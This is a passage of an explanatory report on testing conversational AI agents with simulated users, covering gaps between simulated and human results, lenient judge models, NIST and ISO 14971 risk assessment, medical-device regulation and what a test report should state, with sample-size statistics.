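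The automatic scoring is a bigger concern. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passes. Some people may have been happy with an outcome that broke the shop's rules, but even with a simulator that matches the benchmark's success rate perfectly, a developer still wouldn't know how many customers would be satisfied.

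### Judge models that are too kind

Asking a model to rate the agent doesn't solve this. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same survey as the people, and it rated the quality of the interaction much higher than the people did. Its ratings were higher by 55% of the scale's length for how human-like the agent was and by 18% for overall performance. It also gave noticeably higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was complete.

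The people had taken part in the conversations that GPT-5.1 only read, and repeated questions are probably more annoying to answer than to read. Developers who want to know whether an agent is pleasant to deal with should ask people who have used it.

### A prompt that was meant to add realism

Simulators can be too polite and helpful, so Zhou and colleagues prompted one, GPT-5-mini, to behave more like a person on 50 tasks. The new prompt told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

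| Share of messages, except where stated | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite expressions | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Long dashes | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Signs of emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

The prompt moved politeness and the timing of information closer to the human figures. It also made the simulator twice as uncertain as people, and signs of emotion became rarer even though the prompt included instructions to show frustration. The index fell partly because it is sensitive to rare behaviour. When emotion drops from 1.3% to 0.7% of messages, that feature's score falls from 100 to 70. The worse calibration is harder to dismiss, although the test covered only 50 tasks, and the researchers don't claim that prompting can never work.

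### Can these measures detect a bad simulator?

If a simulator scores well, a developer needs to know which faults would have lowered its score. A different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users working with agents on apps, documents and similar projects. Some users approved broken work, some pursued the wrong goal, and some favoured one agent over the others. The team then checked whether four existing sets of measures gave the faulty users lower scores.

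The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index caught none of the ten faults. It counts features such as message length and politeness across all users, so it can miss a user who pursues the wrong goal in ordinary messages. The test didn't cover the index's other parts, and the team had adapted the index to a different kind of task. The best of the existing sets caught six faults. None of the four detected the users who favoured one agent, a serious fault in a test meant to compare agents.

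The team's own measures detected all ten faults, as expected, since they were designed with these faults in mind. They cover three things: whether the simulator ranks agents as people do, whether its users behave like people as a group, and whether each user keeps the goals, requirements and manner of the person it represents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues scored six simulators on 351 real sessions, and none came first on all three.

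### Do trained user models lower scores because they are realistic?

Agents can score lower with simulators trained on real users' messages, such as UserLM, than with most prompted simulators. This may be because more realistic users are harder to help, in which case the lower scores would be more accurate.

Zhou and colleagues doubt this. They tested UserLM and three other models trained to imitate users or talk like people, and the agent succeeded less often with each of the four than with people. They attribute the lower success rate to the models' limited ability to follow complicated role-playing instructions. UserLM sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. It also used nearly twice as many order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers per message as people did, and it expressed certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

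A lower score with a simulator is more realistic only if it is closer to the score with people, which was 63.6% on these tasks. A simulated score can be too high or too low. UserLM's calibration error was 0.140, slightly worse than the median of 0.123 for all 31 simulators. This result and Gul and colleagues' finding that UserLM conveys only 64% of a task's details both favour Zhou and colleagues' interpretation.

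UserLM's developers, however, tested it on mathematics and programming, where the instructions were simpler than a τ-bench customer's list of conditions. It may be realistic on those tasks and still simulate customers poorly. It also scored higher than most simulators on reactions to errors (80.0), so its training seems to have improved those reactions in a way that prompting often doesn't.

Researchers could settle much of this by excluding the failures in which the simulated user never mentioned a necessary fact. If the agent's success rate then rose to its level with human users, the simulated user's poor instruction-following would explain the low scores. If it stayed low, they could check whether people fail on the same tasks. The newer UserLM-2.0, trained to convey more of the task, would be a good model to test this way.

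### Profiles and people's ratings

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that profiles make simulated users more useful. In the study, 107 people held 909 conversations with nine models, either to get help with a mathematics problem or to write something such as an email or blog post. Afterwards, they rated the model from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then extracted a profile of the user from each conversation, and a simulated user with that profile talked to the same model about the same problem or document. Another copy of GPT-4o rated the result.

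The researchers grouped the conversations by model and by difficulty or type of document, which gave 27 groups for each kind of task. They compared the groups' average ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the groups in the same order. Giving the simulated users profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations instead, the correlation between its ratings and people's was 0.83 for mathematics and 0.89 for writing, so the mathematics result with profiles was close to the highest that could be expected with GPT-4o as the judge.

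Adding detail to a simulated user's profile didn't always help. For mathematics, the best profile described only how the user interacted, such as how long their messages were and whether they asked for explanations. For writing, it helped to add the user's preferences and background. As the profile got longer, the simulated user followed the parts about interaction less reliably.

Differences in method may explain why this result seems to conflict with the prompt that lowered the User-Sim Index. Dou and colleagues described how a particular person had behaved, while Zhou and colleagues gave every simulated customer the same general advice about acting human. The studies also measured different things. A correlation shows whether the simulator ranks models correctly, and it could be strong even if every rating were three points too high.

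The profiles may also have had an unfair advantage, because GPT-4o extracted them from conversations with the same models that the simulated users went on to rate. Someone with a bad maths tutor will probably ask for more repetition and push back more often, and the profile may record this as the person's usual manner. The simulated user would then be difficult with the same tutor and give it a low rating, partly because the profile already reflected the person's bad experience with it. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues include this problem in their list of ten faults. To rule it out, researchers could take profiles from people who used one model and test whether those profiles predict other people's ratings of a different model. This is also closer to what a developer needs, since nobody has yet talked to an unreleased model.

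### Replace simulated users with people, or check them?

Bean and colleagues conclude that simulated patients didn't accurately reflect how people use the models, and that developers and regulators should make testing with people a foundation of evaluation before any deployment in healthcare. Dou and colleagues, by contrast, describe simulated users as an effective, low-cost substitute. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every area the agent covers. The developer would report whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stayed the same when people did the tasks. Seshadri and colleagues would also keep simulation, but they recommend using several simulators and, where possible, checking the results against people from varied backgrounds.

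The disagreement is partly about what the test is for. Bean and colleagues wanted to know whether a chatbot leaves people better off than a search engine, which requires testing real people. Dou and colleagues wanted to rank models, and a simulator can do that reasonably well even when its scores are too high. A developer choosing between 20 versions of an agent can sensibly follow Zhou and colleagues' advice, but a health chatbot also needs a trial like Bean and colleagues' before release.

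Checking an overall success rate isn't very expensive. With about 160 conversations with people and 160 with simulated users, a developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 63.6% and 77.8%. In SimulatorArena, a conversation with a person cost $5.33 for mathematics and $6.50 for writing, compared with about 10 cents for a simulated one, so the 160 conversations with people would cost roughly $1,000. Detecting differences between groups of users requires more conversations, about 310 with each group for the 11-point gap between the two dialect groups. A sample large enough to confirm the average can therefore easily miss a group that the agent serves badly.

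## How the results feed into risk assessment

A hospital can't decide whether to release a chatbot from its failure rate alone, even if an experiment with people has confirmed that rate. The decision also depends on who will use the chatbot, how badly a mistake could hurt them and whether anyone would catch the mistake in time. Developers in the United States often assess these risks using a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. Medical device manufacturers use an international standard, ISO 14971.

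### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size, in any sector. It divides risk management into four functions. GOVERN covers policies and responsibilities and applies across the other three. MAP covers the setting, the users and what could go wrong. MEASURE covers testing, and MANAGE covers what the organisation does about the results, including whether it releases the system.

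Each function has numbered subcategories. The table paraphrases the eight that matter most for simulated-user testing.

| Subcategory | What it covers | What simulated users can add | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.1 | The system's purpose, setting and types of user | Profiles that spell out the developer's assumptions about users | Who the users will really be |
| MAP 5.1 | How likely and how large each impact is | Failure rates for each kind of simulated user | The share of each kind among real users, and the severity of the harm |
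| MEASURE 2.3 | Performance in conditions similar to those of real use | Whole conversations instead of single questions | Evidence that the conditions are similar |
| MEASURE 2.5 | Whether the system is valid and reliable, and where the results stop applying | Repeated runs, which show reliability | Evidence that the advice helps people |
| MEASURE 2.11 | Fairness and bias | The same facts in different ways of speaking | Evidence that the simulator portrays each group faithfully |
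| MEASURE 2.13 | Whether the tests and metrics themselves work | Planted errors and a second simulator | Comparisons with people |
| MANAGE 1.1 | Whether the system achieves its purpose and should go ahead | Failures to fix first | The decision, and the limits it rests on |
| MANAGE 4.1 | Monitoring after release, including users' feedback and incident response | A list of failures to watch for | Reports of what actually happens |

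MEASURE 2.13 is the easiest to neglect, because a developer can run thousands of conversations and report a precise-looking failure rate under MEASURE 2.3 without checking whether the simulator can support that figure. Evidence such as the earlier comparisons between simulated users and people belongs under MEASURE 2.13.

Under another subcategory, MEASURE 2.2, evaluations with human subjects should protect them and represent the relevant population. A purely simulated test has no human subjects. George Mason University's ethics board, for example, classed the antidepressant study as "not research" under the federal definition of research on human subjects. This saves time, but nobody asks the usual questions about who took part.

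### Revisions to the framework

In July 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile as a companion to its *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST's page for the framework still listed no successor to the profile in mid-2026. The profile warns developers against extrapolating a system's performance from narrow or anecdotal tests, and notes that laboratory results may not match real use. It says AI can help with red-teaming and suggests that people and AI may be better at finding different kinds of harm, but it doesn't discuss simulated patients.

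In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. It isn't clear how this affects MEASURE 2.11, where a developer would normally report a gap in performance between patients with limited and proficient health literacy. But the developer can still report the gap under MEASURE 2.3 and 2.5, which cover accuracy, because an aid that often misunderstands people who can't name their medicines is inaccurate for those people.

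On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" (SI stands for super intelligence). The draft keeps the four functions, but the subcategory numbering may change, so developers who cite a numbered subcategory should give the version.

### What the George Mason study covers

Shawon and colleagues use MAP to organise their profiles. The medical part of each profile represents the risk of clinical errors, the linguistic part the risk of misunderstandings, and the behavioural part the risk of conversations going off course. They use MEASURE for the conversations, in which the decision aid did much worse with patients who had limited health literacy.

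The study refers only to whole functions, so readers have to work out which subcategories it addresses. It is strongest on MEASURE 2.11, because it pairs each of its 60 medical profiles with every way of speaking. It partly covers MEASURE 2.13 by planting errors to test the raters. But it doesn't compare its simulated patients with real ones, so it can't show that the test conditions resemble real use.

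The researchers also don't cover most of MAP 5.1. They don't estimate how many of the aid's users would have limited literacy, or grade how serious each error would be. They leave risk analysis for a particular deployment to future work.

The results also help in judging how an error would come to light. Doctors usually need six to twelve weeks to tell whether an antidepressant is working, so a patient could take the wrong one for a long time before anyone noticed. And if trained raters reading transcripts disagreed about subtle changes to a diagnosis, staff monitoring live conversations are unlikely to do better. Both points make errors worse than their frequency suggests and belong in a monitoring plan under MANAGE 4.1.

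For MANAGE, Shawon and colleagues propose fixes such as asking clarifying questions and searching in several passes. They also want the aid's owners to decide, before approval, who reviews its recommendations and what happens when the aid's confidence is low. They insist that the literacy gap be reduced before release but don't propose a maximum acceptable miss rate. Without that limit, the developer can't tell whether a fix is good enough, and somebody will be tempted to set the limit after seeing the new results.

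### Weighting the results by who will use the system

An overall miss rate for the antidepressant aid must be weighted by the mix of people who use it, as the 8.5% for the hypothetical health chatbot was. The table compares the rate when all user groups are the same size with the rate at a hypothetical clinic where most patients have limited literacy. A miss is a fact for which the right database entry didn't rank first.

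| Health literacy | Miss rate | Share if groups are equal | Share in the assumed clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 52.4% | 33.3% | 60% |
| Functional | 30.4% | 33.3% | 30% |
| Proficient | 18.1% | 33.3% | 10% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **33.6%** | **42.4%** |

For the clinic, the rate is 0.6 × 52.4% + 0.3 × 30.4% + 0.1 × 18.1% = 42.4%. If the proportions were reversed, with 10% limited and 60% proficient, it would be 25.2%. The rate for the same aid, calculated from the same test, therefore depends heavily on where the aid is used.

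The average also doesn't show which patients the errors affect. In the assumed clinic, patients with limited literacy account for about 74% of the missed facts. A developer who limits only the overall rate could meet that limit by improving the aid only for other patients, so it is safer to set a limit for each group as well.

A clinic could estimate the proportion of its patients at each literacy level by giving a sample of them a short health-literacy questionnaire. But the miss rates could still be wrong, because they come from simulated patients. Suppose real patients with limited literacy write less vaguely than the simulated ones, and their true miss rate is 35.3%, halfway between the simulated rates for limited and proficient literacy. The clinic's overall rate would then fall from 42.4% to 32.1%, which more than cancels the effect of the weighting.

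Two other problems are specific to this study. The 30.4% rate comes from a more difficult mix of patients than the other two rates. The calculation also leaves out the profile with depressed speech, which had a miss rate of 38.0%, even though everyone who uses this aid has depression. A real assessment would require knowing how many patients have both limited literacy and depressed speech, a combination the study never simulated.

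### From a hazard to a harm

The 42.4% is a share of medical facts, not of patients, let alone patients who get hurt.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes ISO 14971, which defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024) explains that a hazard can lead to harm through a sequence of events that creates a hazardous situation.

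In the example of the man with the sore back, the hazard is a chatbot that may recommend ibuprofen to someone on warfarin. The events are that it does so, that he believes it and that he finds the ibuprofen in the house. Once he has swallowed it he is in a hazardous situation, because he now has both drugs in his body. The harm is a serious bleed, which may or may not follow. Manufacturers often split the probability in two:

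P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. Simulated conversations measure only how often the chatbot gives the dangerous advice, which is part of P₁. They can't show whether a real user would follow the advice, because a simulated user can't act on it.

The antidepressant aid involves a further step, because a missed fact matters only if it changes the recommendation. The study found that recommendations, like the matching, were worse for patients with limited literacy. For example, suppose that 35 of every 100 patients at the assumed clinic get the wrong recommendation.

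The study does not cover the remaining steps, so the figures for those are invented too. Suppose a doctor reviews every recommendation and stops four out of five of the wrong ones. Seven patients in 100 then start the wrong drug. If one in ten of them is harmed by side effects or weeks of untreated depression, 0.7 patients per 100 are harmed. But a busy doctor who trusts the aid might stop only one in five of the wrong recommendations. In that case 28 patients start the wrong drug and 2.8 are harmed, which is four times as many, even though the aid and its test results are the same.

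This is why Shawon and colleagues argue that the potential for harm depends on how the aid is used in care. They consider the gaps manageable when a clinician supervises, but expect them to cause more harm when patients use the aid directly and have little access to a doctor.

### Estimating the probability of harm by simulation

In *Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify both parts of the chain, using the example of a chatbot talking to someone who may be suicidal. They tested 14 open-source models, from 270 million to 70 billion parameters, as safety filters to detect suicidal thoughts, requests for therapy, and conversations that have turned into something like therapy. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the test material, and psychiatrists checked it. The researchers then used the filters' miss rates to estimate P₁ and P₂.

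Their estimates ranged from 2 in 100 million to 2.6 in 10,000 for P₁, and from about 7 in 100,000 to nearly 1 in 100 for P₂. Larger models generally did better, with some notable exceptions.

The wide range is useful because it shows how much the choice of filter can matter. The absolute numbers are less trustworthy. A filter's miss rate measures how often the software overlooks a suicidal person, but not how often that person is then injured. The injury rate has to come from clinical evidence or an assumption, and a tenfold error in that assumption causes a tenfold error in the risk estimate. The test material is also weak because Gemini made frequent errors when it wrote the suicidal and therapy-like examples.

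Kalinich and colleagues say that the method helps to quantify uncertainty and identify where real-world evidence is needed, but doesn't replace regulators' judgement. Used this way, the calculation is worth doing even with poor inputs. If the answer barely changes when the developer varies one assumption but changes a lot with another, the second is the one to study in real patients.

### Adding severity

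Clinicians have to judge severity. *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation* describes a preliminary exercise of this kind, which graded the possible consequences of five chatbot replies on a five-point scale but left out likelihood. The George Mason study measured how often errors occurred, but not how serious they were. Neither study estimates risk as ISO 14971 defines it, because that requires both likelihood and severity.

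Combining likelihood and severity into one score isn't simple. *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* calculates risk by multiplying likelihood by severity, with a number for each level. Suppose a nuisance scores 1 and a death scores 5. A nuisance that affects 50 users in 1,000 then counts the same as a failure that kills 10 in 1,000, which no hospital would accept. The scale needs much larger steps at the top, or the developer can set a separate limit for the most severe harms.

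The probabilities may be just as rough. *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices* points out that the "probabilities" in manufacturers' risk files are often not probabilities in the mathematical sense. Simulated tests can improve on a guess such as "unlikely" for the first steps of the chain, as long as the developer doesn't treat the estimates for the remaining steps as equally precise.

MATRIX, the test that gave each hazard its own simulated patient, covers a different part of the standard. Lim and colleagues say their approach aligns with ISO 14971, and a risk analysis starts from a list like their 40 hazards. But the test only passes or fails each conversation, so a clumsy reply to small talk counts as much in the pass rate as a missed emergency. A manufacturer would still have to add the severity of each hazard and the chance that it reaches a patient.

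### What European and US regulators require

Regulators rely on ISO 14971, although it isn't a law. *Using Medical Device Standards for Design and Risk Management* lists the standard's six stages, which run from risk analysis through risk control to the information manufacturers collect after the product is on sale. Simulated users can help with the early stages and with checking whether a risk control works.

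In the European Union, a chatbot that counts as a medical device falls under the Medical Device Regulation. According to *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices*, the Regulation requires a continuous risk-management process tied to clinical evaluation and to surveillance after sale, but doesn't prescribe methods. A manufacturer can therefore look for hazards with simulated users, though this doesn't replace the clinical evaluation. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general capabilities of language models conflict with the Regulation's established approach, in which the provider defines and estimates a device's risks.

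The EU AI Act of 2024 adds explicit testing duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Under Article 9, providers must test these systems before putting them on the market, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance and suited to each system's purpose. They must also consider foreseeable misuse and whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. Tests may include trials in real-world conditions.

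A simulated test can meet the requirement to set thresholds in advance. For instance, the developer of the antidepressant aid could specify that the right entry must rank first for at least 90% of medicines at every literacy level. It is less clear whether a result with simulated patients shows that the aid performs consistently for its intended purpose, which is to advise real ones. The Act doesn't mention simulated users, so it leaves this question open.

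These duties don't yet bind AI in medical devices. The Act as passed applies them from August 2, 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. For high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as triaging emergency patients, the original date was August 2, 2026, and the Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest. Developers of those systems should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

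The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The law exempts some decision-support software, but only if it is meant for health professionals, so an aid that advises patients directly doesn't qualify. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and those used in mental health a year later. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the FDA recommends reporting performance for subgroups of patients and planning how to monitor the device after release. The George Mason literacy results are a subgroup analysis of this kind, but with simulated patients.

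The FDA accepts some evidence from simulations. Its 2023 guidance on computational modelling covers models built on physics or known mechanisms, such as a simulation of the stress on an implant. The manufacturer has to state what question the model will be used to answer and show that it is credible enough for that purpose. The evidence has to be stronger when a wrong answer would be more dangerous. The guidance excludes stand-alone machine-learning models, so a language model playing a patient doesn't qualify. But the principle of judging credibility by purpose would suit simulated patients well, because a simulator might be credible enough to find failures but not to estimate how often they will occur.

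Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has been involved in work on synthetic data in device development. Lim and colleagues draw three principles from it: fidelity, representativeness and transparency. Transparency is the easiest for a simulated test to satisfy, because the developer can publish every prompt and transcript. Fidelity and representativeness require comparisons with real patients.

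None of these laws, frameworks or guidance documents recognises simulated users as a substitute for patients. A manufacturer can include the results in its risk file, but has to justify the conclusions it draws from them.

### Does citing a framework make a weak test look stronger?

Shawon and colleagues write that their three kinds of profile provide "comprehensive MAP and MEASURE coverage". A sceptic might object that this uses the authority of NIST, a government agency, to support a test that nobody has validated with real patients. NIST doesn't certify tests. Claiming alignment with MEASURE is easy, because NIST's framework is general enough to fit any sector and almost any experiment measures something.

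Some details of the study support the sceptic. It sets out five "trustworthiness requirements" that it describes as aligned with the framework: controllability, coherence, variability, efficiency and transparency. Only transparency is on NIST's list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI, which also includes validity and reliability, safety, security, explainability, privacy and fairness. The five requirements also apply to the simulated patients' medical profiles, not to the decision aid. For example, the study treats efficiency as demonstrated because its profiles are much shorter than real health records, which makes the test cheaper to run but isn't evidence that the aid is safe. The study also leaves out much of MAP 5.1 and MEASURE 2.13, so its coverage isn't comprehensive by the framework's own standard.

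In its defence, the study openly states that it addresses two of the four functions, that nobody has compared its conversations with real ones, and that a real-world trial is planned. Using the framework doesn't validate the test, but it lets a critic go through the subcategories and see what is missing, as in the table at the start of this section. Most research on language models in healthcare also does less for vulnerable groups. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of 78 studies, found that 69 relied on benchmarks or simulations, and that only five had planned in advance to check results for subgroups.

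This defence works for a developer who goes through the subcategories one by one and admits which of them lack evidence, but not for one who just claims to be "aligned with the NIST AI RMF". A hospital should ignore that phrase in a vendor's brochure and would learn more by asking what the vendor has done under MEASURE 2.13, since a vendor that has never compared its simulated users with real ones will have little to show.

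## What a report on simulated-user testing should state

A vendor can give a hospital a useful comparison of its simulated users with real people only if it kept the right records. As of December 2026, there seems to be no reporting standard specifically for tests with simulated users. Two guidelines for medical AI come closest, and researchers have published some narrower recommendations.

### What existing guidelines cover

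The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) is for studies in which researchers question a chatbot and evaluate its health advice. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) sets out its 12 items and 39 subitems. Before that, 531 people rated the candidate items in two rounds of a survey. Six journals published the guideline simultaneously, according to the EQUATOR Network, which promotes clear reporting of health research.

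Under CHART, authors state the chatbot's name, version and release date, the dates and places of the queries, the standard for a correct answer, who graded the answers and how they chose the sample size. They also provide their prompts and all the chatbot's replies. A report on a test with simulated users should include all of this too, but none of CHART's 39 subitems covers the simulated user.

*A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* followed CHART and asked five chatbots the same 61 questions, one at a time, so readers can see from a list of the questions exactly what each chatbot was asked. A simulated user generates its messages during the conversation, so a report on simulated-user testing should include both the messages and the instructions that produced them.

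CHART probably lacks an item on simulated users because Huo and colleagues based it on 137 studies from the first year after ChatGPT's release, fewer than 40% of which gave basic details such as the date or the number of prompts. They planned to review new developments every six months until 2026 and to change an item only if at least 90% of a standing panel agreed, so they could still add one on simulated users.

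TRIPOD-LLM (July 2024) covers studies that develop or evaluate a language model for healthcare. Some of its 50 subitems apply only to certain designs or tasks, including conversational agents. It calls for more technical detail than CHART, including the model's last training date and settings such as temperature. It also calls for a description of where the evaluation data came from, how far human graders agreed and, where applicable, how well automatic scores match human judgement.

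A careful developer could apply most of this to a simulated user by treating the simulator as a second model and the profiles as evaluation data. But TRIPOD-LLM doesn't state this explicitly, so a report could arguably follow both guidelines and still barely describe the simulated users.

Many researchers leave out even details that the guidelines cover. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies and found that none gave its prompts in full, three gave no information about them, and only one cited TRIPOD-LLM. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that summarise clinical evidence, sets a better example. It goes through both checklists row by row, gives a reason whenever an item doesn't apply, and notes that its abstract leaves out the models' names. A developer could do the same and add rows for the simulator.

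Zhou and colleagues offer the closest thing to guidance on simulated users. They recommend that benchmark builders report behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately, describe the people used for comparison, and use one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another to evaluate it. They don't cover stopping rules or how to count repeated runs.

Other proposals deal with related problems. For simulated feedback on early product designs, *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) proposes comparing the feedback with public data, publishing the study materials and giving confidence intervals. It says that the method doesn't replace studies with people. *Persuasive chatbot-based interventions for depression* recommends what to report about chatbots that treat depression, including technical data.

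### The items

The table combines this guidance with the evidence on simulated users. Items marked "Adapted" extend a guideline's reporting requirement for the agent, the data or the graders to the simulator or the judge model. Items marked "Inferred" are based only on that evidence.

| What to report | Why readers need it | Study that shows it matters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator's model, version and full prompt | A different model can change the agent's score | Seshadri and colleagues: a range of nearly nine points across four models | Adapted from CHART and TRIPOD-LLM |
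| Everything else the simulator was told | Extra instructions can make the test easier or harder | Zhou and colleagues: a prompt meant to add realism made success rates less accurate | Inferred |
| Where the profiles came from and whom they leave out | The test can't find failures that affect only missing users | Kyung and colleagues: no patients with slurred speech, a common sign of stroke | Adapted from CHART and TRIPOD-LLM |
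| The stopping rule | Users who can't leave give the agent extra chances | Sabour and colleagues: only one simulator could walk out on a dismissive therapist | Inferred |
| The number of profiles and of runs per profile | Repeats add less information than new profiles | Bean and colleagues: ten repeats nearly always ended the same way | Adapted from CHART |
| Results with a second simulator | A finding may depend on one model's habits | Schatzmann and colleagues: a system's score halved with a different simulator | Recommended by Seshadri and colleagues |
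| The simulator's error rate for each kind of profile | The simulator's mistakes can look like the agent's | Shawon and colleagues: 10.0% of distracted patients' facts were invented | Inferred |
| How well the judge model matches people, including on subtle errors | High overall agreement can hide missed errors | Shawon and colleagues: κ fell from 0.78 to 0.24 on altered facts | Adapted from TRIPOD-LLM |
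| Results for each group of users | An average can hide a group that the agent serves badly | Seshadri and colleagues: an 11-point gap between dialect groups | Recommended by Zhou and colleagues |
| Any comparison with people, and who they were | Success with a simulator may not carry over | Bean and colleagues: simulated patients did much better than people | Recommended by Zhou and colleagues |
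| The claim that the test is meant to support | Readers can judge whether the evidence is of the right kind | Jamil and Schmitt: a 61.4% failure rate that doesn't apply to ordinary users | Recommended by Zhou and colleagues |

A report should list the simulator's full instructions separately from the user profile, because the profile is often only part of them. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives its simulated user a persona, a hidden adversarial goal, and instructions to probe for the problem being measured. Ordinary users have no such goal, so a reader who saw only the personas would mistake the failure rate for the one to expect with ordinary users.

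The benchmark reports other choices well. Its researchers picked Claude Sonnet 5 from six candidates after five of their own experts rated each model's realism without knowing which model it was. They also state that every conversation lasted at most six turns and that each scenario ran once with each model under test. These details show readers that the choice of simulator rested on only ten scenarios, and that the benchmark did not test whether a model that passed a scenario would pass it again.

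Full prompts also help readers spot unintended changes. Suppose a developer edits one line of a profile so that the man with the sore back no longer knows the word "warfarin". The model playing him may also make him older, more worried or less talkative, and the agent may do worse because of one of those changes. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) develops a formal account of this problem, called confounding, in experiments with simulated users. A developer can reduce it by specifying the same age, mood and talkativeness in both versions of the profile, and readers who have both sets of transcripts can look for any remaining unintended differences.

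One simulator in *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing systems that recommend products, has a separate prompt for its stopping rule, which it uses to decide whether to continue before writing each message. Stopping rules can fail. The grading rubric in *ARGUS* (2026) marks a simulator down if it says goodbye without sending the agreed stop signal or gets stuck repeating itself. A report should therefore count how many conversations ended because the user was satisfied, gave up, reached the limit or malfunctioned. It should also give the results with and without the malfunctions, because leaving them out may remove the hardest cases.

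The report should state which conversations the developer used to write a judge model's instructions, because a judge checked on those same conversations will look more accurate than it is. Shawon and colleagues used 45 conversations to write the instructions and a separate set to check the judge against people.

A report should state how it compared simulated users with people, because "validated against human data" can describe very different checks. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists examples from research that uses language models in place of participants. One team compared simulated offers in economic games with field data from small-scale societies. Another compared a model's ratings with people's and also checked whether the model gave the same ratings twice, but this second check shows only that the model is consistent.

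A report should also state who the human participants were. Zhou and colleagues recruited US adults aged 18 to 80, with an average age of 39, through the survey platform Prolific. About 44% were female and 34% were not White. A hospital whose patients are mostly over 70 can tell from these details that the comparison provides little evidence about them.

### How many conversations, and from how many profiles

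If 500 independent conversations produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/500, or 0.6%. This bound is the failure rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 500 conversations, so (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05.

The 500 conversations in the George Mason study weren't independent, because they came from 60 medical profiles. Conversations that share a profile tend to end alike. The within-profile correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any other two conversations and 1 if they always end the same way. A test with n conversations, and an average of m per profile, is worth about

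n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 500 conversations from 60 profiles, m is about 8.3. If ρ is 0.3, the test is worth 500/3.2, or about 156 independent conversations, and the upper bound rises to 3/156, or 1.9%.

| Within-profile correlation | Equivalent independent conversations | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 288 | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 156 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 60 | 5.0% |

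The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. The developer can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because every conversation ended the same way. They have to estimate it from an earlier version of the agent that did fail, or give the bound for several values. The correlation can be high. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between repeats was close to 1.

The formula is also only approximate here, because it is meant for averages. A beta-binomial model, in which each profile has its own failure rate, gives a bound of about 1.3% for the same correlation, so 1.9% is somewhat cautious. It is still far enough from 0.6% to change a decision.

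All of these bounds describe simulated conversations, not conversations with patients.

Running more conversations with the same profiles soon stops helping. Suppose a chatbot fails 30% of the time with 5% of the profiles a developer could have written and never fails with the rest, so its overall failure rate is 1.5%. A random set of 60 profiles has a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of containing none of the troublesome ones, in which case the developer would see no failures even after 10,000 conversations. With 500 different profiles and one conversation each, the chance of drawing none is practically zero.

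Clustering also matters when some conversations fail. If 40 of the 500 conversations fail, the rate is 8%, and the usual margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points. If conversations from the same profile have a correlation of 0.3, the margin is about 4.3 points. When there are plenty of failures, a developer can use the bootstrap instead of assuming a correlation. A program draws 60 profiles at random from the original 60, allowing repeats, and recalculates the failure rate from all their conversations. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. The program has to draw whole profiles, because drawing individual conversations would treat them as independent.

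### Rewriting "tested on 10,000 users"

A vendor that ran 10,000 simulated conversations could mislead a hospital by claiming its system was "tested on 10,000 users", because most readers would take "users" to mean people. The claim also doesn't state how many different users the simulator played, which could be ten or 10,000.

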